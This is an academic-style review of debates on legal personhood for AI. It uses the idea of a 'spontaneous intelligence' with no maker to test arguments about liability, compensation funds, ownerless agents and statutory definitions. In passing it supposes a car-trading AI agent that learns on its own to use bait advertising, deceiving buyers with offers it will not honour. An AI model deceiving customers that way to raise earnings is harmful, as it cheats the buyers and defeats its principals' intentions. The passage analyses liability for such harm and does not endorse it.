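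The best reply is that spontaneous intelligence (SI), which has no maker, works like a control in an experiment. AI systems differ from humans in several ways at once: people make them, sell them, own them and can usually switch them off. Someone who opposes AI personhood may not know which of these differences their opposition rests on. If they would accept personhood for SI, their objection was about liability, and better liability rules could address it. If they would still oppose it, their objection must rest on something else, such as doubt that any machine can be conscious. The shield objection depended heavily on the machine having people who made or owned it, unlike the objection that the machine could not pay.

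Real cases can also come close to SI in the ways that matter to a victim. Someone might release an AI agent anonymously, or its maker might go bankrupt while copies keep running. If such a system ruined a freight company's records, the company would gain little from knowing that the system had a maker. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, describes how several American states have changed their business law to accommodate businesses run entirely by computer code. She opens with Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 story of a "Personless Corporation", which ends up without owners or staff. That company starts with a registration and assets, so a creditor has something to claim against. The story suggests that a legal person can lose all its people and still pay its debts, which SI without any money could not do.

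The reply does not make SI a good guide to policy. SI can show that an argument depends on the AI having a maker, but not how often victims fail to find one or whether a compensation fund would be worth its cost. For questions about rights, a less extreme case may be more useful. In *Artificial intelligences and legal persons as rule of law subjects*, Burgess and Chia Matallana (2025) discuss the "digients" of the novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, non-human beings that people raise and train and that have features of both humans and property. They ask whether the rule of law could protect digients against arbitrary state power, and whether digients would need to be legal persons to get that protection. Digients are much closer than SI to the AI that companies build, because people train them and care about them.

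## How later scholars have cited and used the article

Lord Sales drew on Chen and Burgess's comparison of robots with companies in a lecture the year the article appeared, and he did not dispute it. None of the points he borrowed depends on spontaneous intelligence (SI).

Novelli and colleagues cite the article once, in their survey of the debate on AI personhood. They group recent theoretical work by approach: some scholars treat personhood as a matter of degree, some look for a balance between legal rules and the values behind them, and others use AI in thought experiments. Chen and Burgess are their only example of the last approach. The survey mentions them in half a sentence and neither describes nor assesses their experiment. Describing it as a thought experiment about AI also blurs its main point, because spontaneous intelligence (SI) has no maker and so is not artificial. The article's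 subtitle lists AI with humans, companies and animals as the four categories whose differences SI is meant to call into question.

Some later work on the same questions does not cite the article. Novelli (2022), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, and Mocanu both cite Solum and also Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, but not Chen and Burgess. These few works cannot show how widely scholars have read the article. Novelli and his co-authors on the survey found a notable increase in publications on AI personhood between 2018 and 2024, the period in which the article appeared, with much of the increase on narrower problems such as criminal liability and ownership.

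Burgess returned to the subject in 2025 with the article on digients, which are made by people, like nearly all the machines in the recent literature.

### Why SI is easy to leave out

Novelli and colleagues open their survey with a story by the jurist Gustav Schwarz. Some ancient philosophers wake after centuries of sleep and see a streetcar moving without a horse. One decides that the horse must be invisible, another that a past or future horse is pulling the streetcar, and a third that the streetcar company is a kind of organism with a will of its own. In later versions, another philosopher asks how people control the new force, and for what purpose. Most legal scholars now ask this last question about AI, but it has no answer for spontaneous intelligence (SI) because nobody controls it.

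Definitions can also exclude SI. Novelli takes his from an expert group appointed by the European Commission, which described AI systems as software, and possibly hardware, "designed by humans". This definition leaves no room to ask whether having a designer should matter, the question SI raises, though it is a sensible choice for someone advising lawmakers about products on the market.

Novelli's argument would otherwise suit SI quite well. He is interested in harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. His example is a software agent that trades in used cars and learns that it earns more with bait advertising, attracting buyers with offers it will not honour. Its owner never told it to do this, and its developer did not make a mistake.

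He proposes that such an agent could be a legal person with its own assets. The people who develop, supply and use it would contribute to those assets, and the agent could add to them by trading or investing. A public register would show how much money it had. Humans would remain liable for their own negligence, so the agent's money would cover only harm caused by its autonomy.

Suppose that 200 buyers lose €300 each, or €60,000 in total. The developer, the car dealer and the sales platform have paid in a total of €50,000, and the agent has kept €12,000 of its earnings, so all the buyers get their money back. Without the earnings, they would get €250 each. If the agent were SI, nobody would have paid anything in, and the buyers would share only the €12,000, or €60 each. Novelli's reason for granting personhood, that no human is to blame, applies to SI at least as strongly as to the trading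 agent, but his way of funding compensation does not apply to SI.

He accepts that sharing the cost of accidents could weaken a manufacturer's incentive to prevent them, but replies that this has not happened in the car industry, because buyers want safe cars and the law requires certified safety devices. This reply depends on there being a market. Nobody buys SI, so customers could not favour safe SI over dangerous SI.

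Software is also easy to copy, which makes it hard to tell which agent did what. Novelli suggests giving each agent a protected digital signature for its legal acts. If an agent changed itself too much, the authorities could cancel the signature, and its contracts would no longer be valid. That might restrain a trading agent, which needs people to accept its contracts, but it would do little about an intelligence that overwrites a company's records, which requires no signature.

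Novelli is fairly cautious about the scheme. He thinks ordinary strict liability might be enough if blameless accidents turn out to be rare. He also accepts that compulsory insurance might be better, because it spreads the cost in much the same way without giving AI systems so much power.

### AI agents without an owner

The nearest real counterpart to SI is an AI agent that no longer has an owner. Someone could set up an agent to find paid work and cover its own server bills, and it might keep running after that person died or went bankrupt. If contributors in a dozen countries had written the code and given it away, anyone the agent harmed might have nobody to sue.

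Novelli and colleagues expect AI agents to act more and more as proxies for their users, which they think will raise questions about guardianship and representation. An ownerless agent has nobody to act for, but guardianship law could still help, because a court can appoint a guardian for a child who has no parents. An agent's guardian would need some way of controlling it, and would presumably want to be paid.

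If the car dealer went out of business and the trading agent kept selling, an ordinary insurance policy would lapse once nobody paid the premium. Under Novelli's scheme, the €50,000 would still be there, because the dealer and the others had paid it in beforehand. This is a better case for giving an AI system its own money than any in which there is a solvent owner to sue.

This is still a weak case for personhood. A legislature could require the dealer to deposit the €50,000 with a regulator before the agent started trading, and let cheated buyers claim against the deposit. The agent's €12,000 in earnings are harder to deal with, because it is unclear who owns them once the dealer's business no longer exists. In many countries, property without an owner goes to the state. The law could make the agent the owner, or it could just let the buyers claim first.

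The main difference from spontaneous intelligence (SI) is that somebody launched the agent. The law can therefore impose conditions before the launch, which is impossible with SI. These could include a deposit, a working off switch and a named person to take over if the owner disappears. A company that rents out servers could refuse to run an agent that did not meet them. Some people would ignore the rules, and a victim of their agents would be in almost the same position as a victim of SI, but the rules could still reduce the number of such agents.

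Courts are unlikely to fill the gap by declaring ownerless agents to be persons. Katherine Forrest, whose work Novelli and colleagues discuss, expects the first American rulings on the status of AI to come from trial courts, where judges can establish the facts and might show some flexibility. Appeal courts would probably be more conservative. She sees the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which has helped excluded groups gain rights before, as a possible route to personhood.

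Novelli and his co-authors think AI systems would have to exercise rights and fill social roles in practice for a long time before the law fully recognised them, as companies did. An ownerless agent that had paid its suppliers on time for twenty years might be accepted in this way. But the agents most likely to end up in court are those that have cheated or injured someone, and they would be poor candidates.

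### Comparing AI with animals and companies

Mocanu reports an objection by the legal scholar Sylwia Wojtczak to comparisons like Chen and Burgess's. Wojtczak argues that basing the status of AI on analogies with animals or companies suggests that all entities can be ranked by how much they resemble human beings. An AI system would then get only a lesser version of human status, and lawmakers would have to decide where it ranks.

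Spontaneous intelligence (SI) shows the problem with ranking entities on a single scale. It might make contracts as an adult human does yet lack a deer's capacity to feel pain, so it has no single place in the ranking. This objection is much weaker against comparing entities one feature at a time.

Mocanu herself suggests thinking of personhood as a gradient, on which it matters which rights an entity has as well as how many. She also describes a proposal for "nonpersonal subjects", which would be neither persons nor things. An animal in this category would have one right, to have its interests considered whenever a legal decision affected it. For example, a court deciding whether a marsh could be drained would have to consider the interests of the otters living there, but they would have no right to own the marsh.

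Partial legal capacity, the German legal status she examines in most detail, grants rights according to an entity's function. An AI system that orders stock for a shop would get the power to make purchase contracts, and lawmakers would not have to justify denying it unrelated rights, such as a pension. This works well for machines that serve somebody, but SI has no assigned function, so a lawmaker who went by function would have no basis for granting it any rights. Those rights would have to come from SI's own nature, for instance from evidence that it could suffer, or from a use that people later found for it.

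Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021) draw the boundaries more generally in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*. They separate three questions that people often conflate when arguing about personhood: what makes something a legal person, what follows from being one, and why the law should connect the two. For example, being human is enough to make a newborn baby a legal person. The baby therefore has rights, including the right to inherit. The law should connect the two because of values such as dignity and the protection of the vulnerable.

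They doubt that any one property, such as intelligence or the capacity to feel, could settle the matter for every kind of entity. Where the reasons are still in dispute, they recommend an intermediate idea, "legal subjectivity", which requires only that an entity has, or could acquire, at least one right or duty. Italian courts have used this idea to hold that damages are due for an injury to an unborn child, although Italian law does not treat the child as a person before birth.

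A legislature might give spontaneous intelligence (SI) the right to a hearing before anyone deletes it, without deciding whether it is a person. The burden would be small if SI turned out to have no inner life, and the protection would matter a great deal if it did. The right would not help anyone SI had harmed.

The same approach carries a risk for AI systems with owners. The three authors suggest that such systems might move towards full personality if the law limited their owners' liability to the money committed to the systems. A dealer who had committed €20,000 to the trading agent would then owe no more than that, however many buyers lost money. This closely resembles the liability shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned about, and lawmakers could create it without calling the agent a person.

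Brain implants may also make it harder to draw a boundary between humans and AI. Novelli and colleagues consider the possibility that an AI device could become part of its user's mind. The device would then need no legal status of its own, because it would share the user's, and the user might have to answer for what it did. Other people might also have to give up their property rights in it. If a woman leased a memory implant and missed three payments, the manufacturer could not repossess it as a finance company would a car, even though the implant has a known maker and she signed a contract.

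### Putting the boundary into a statute

Some recent writers have considered what a law on AI personhood should contain. In *Persona Ex Machina*, Mejia (2025) sets out an amendment to the Civil Code of the Philippines. The Code lists the state, public institutions and private companies as juridical persons, and the amendment would add artificially intelligent entities, physical or software, that have passed the Turing Test. Mejia thinks that adopting it now could cause more problems than it solved, and would prefer separate legislation on AI first.

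The test is a strange way for Mejia to decide who pays for damage. A self-driving car that had injured many people would not qualify if it could not hold a conversation, while a chatbot that had never hurt anyone might. The clause would also need a pass mark. Mejia says a machine has to fool seven out of ten interrogators, but Turing's 1950 prediction was closer to three in ten.

It is unclear whether the clause would cover SI, which could pass the test but is not artificial. One could make a similar argument about the Idaho and Utah laws, which Liebman sees as a backlash against campaigns for animals, nature and sentient AI. Anyone drafting a law for or against AI personhood has to decide whether "artificial" refers to how an intelligence came about or to what it runs on. The two go together in every existing system, so careless drafting does no harm at present.

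In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) seeks a middle way, in which the law would recognise AI systems for limited purposes and in particular contexts while humans kept ultimate liability. Baeyaert argues that companies are a misleading model for AI because the law can hold a company's directors and shareholders to their duties. Baeyaert also finds that the EU, the United States and China have all been reluctant to make AI a legal person and have preferred to regulate the people and organisations that build and use it. Chesterman likewise argues that states could grant AI personality but should not.

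Baeyaert's condition is sound for the AI systems that companies sell, and it answers much of the worry about liability shields. But it also makes recognition depend on finding a human to hold liable. Spontaneous intelligence could never meet that condition, and an agent would stop meeting it when its owner disappeared, which is when its victims would most need someone to sue.
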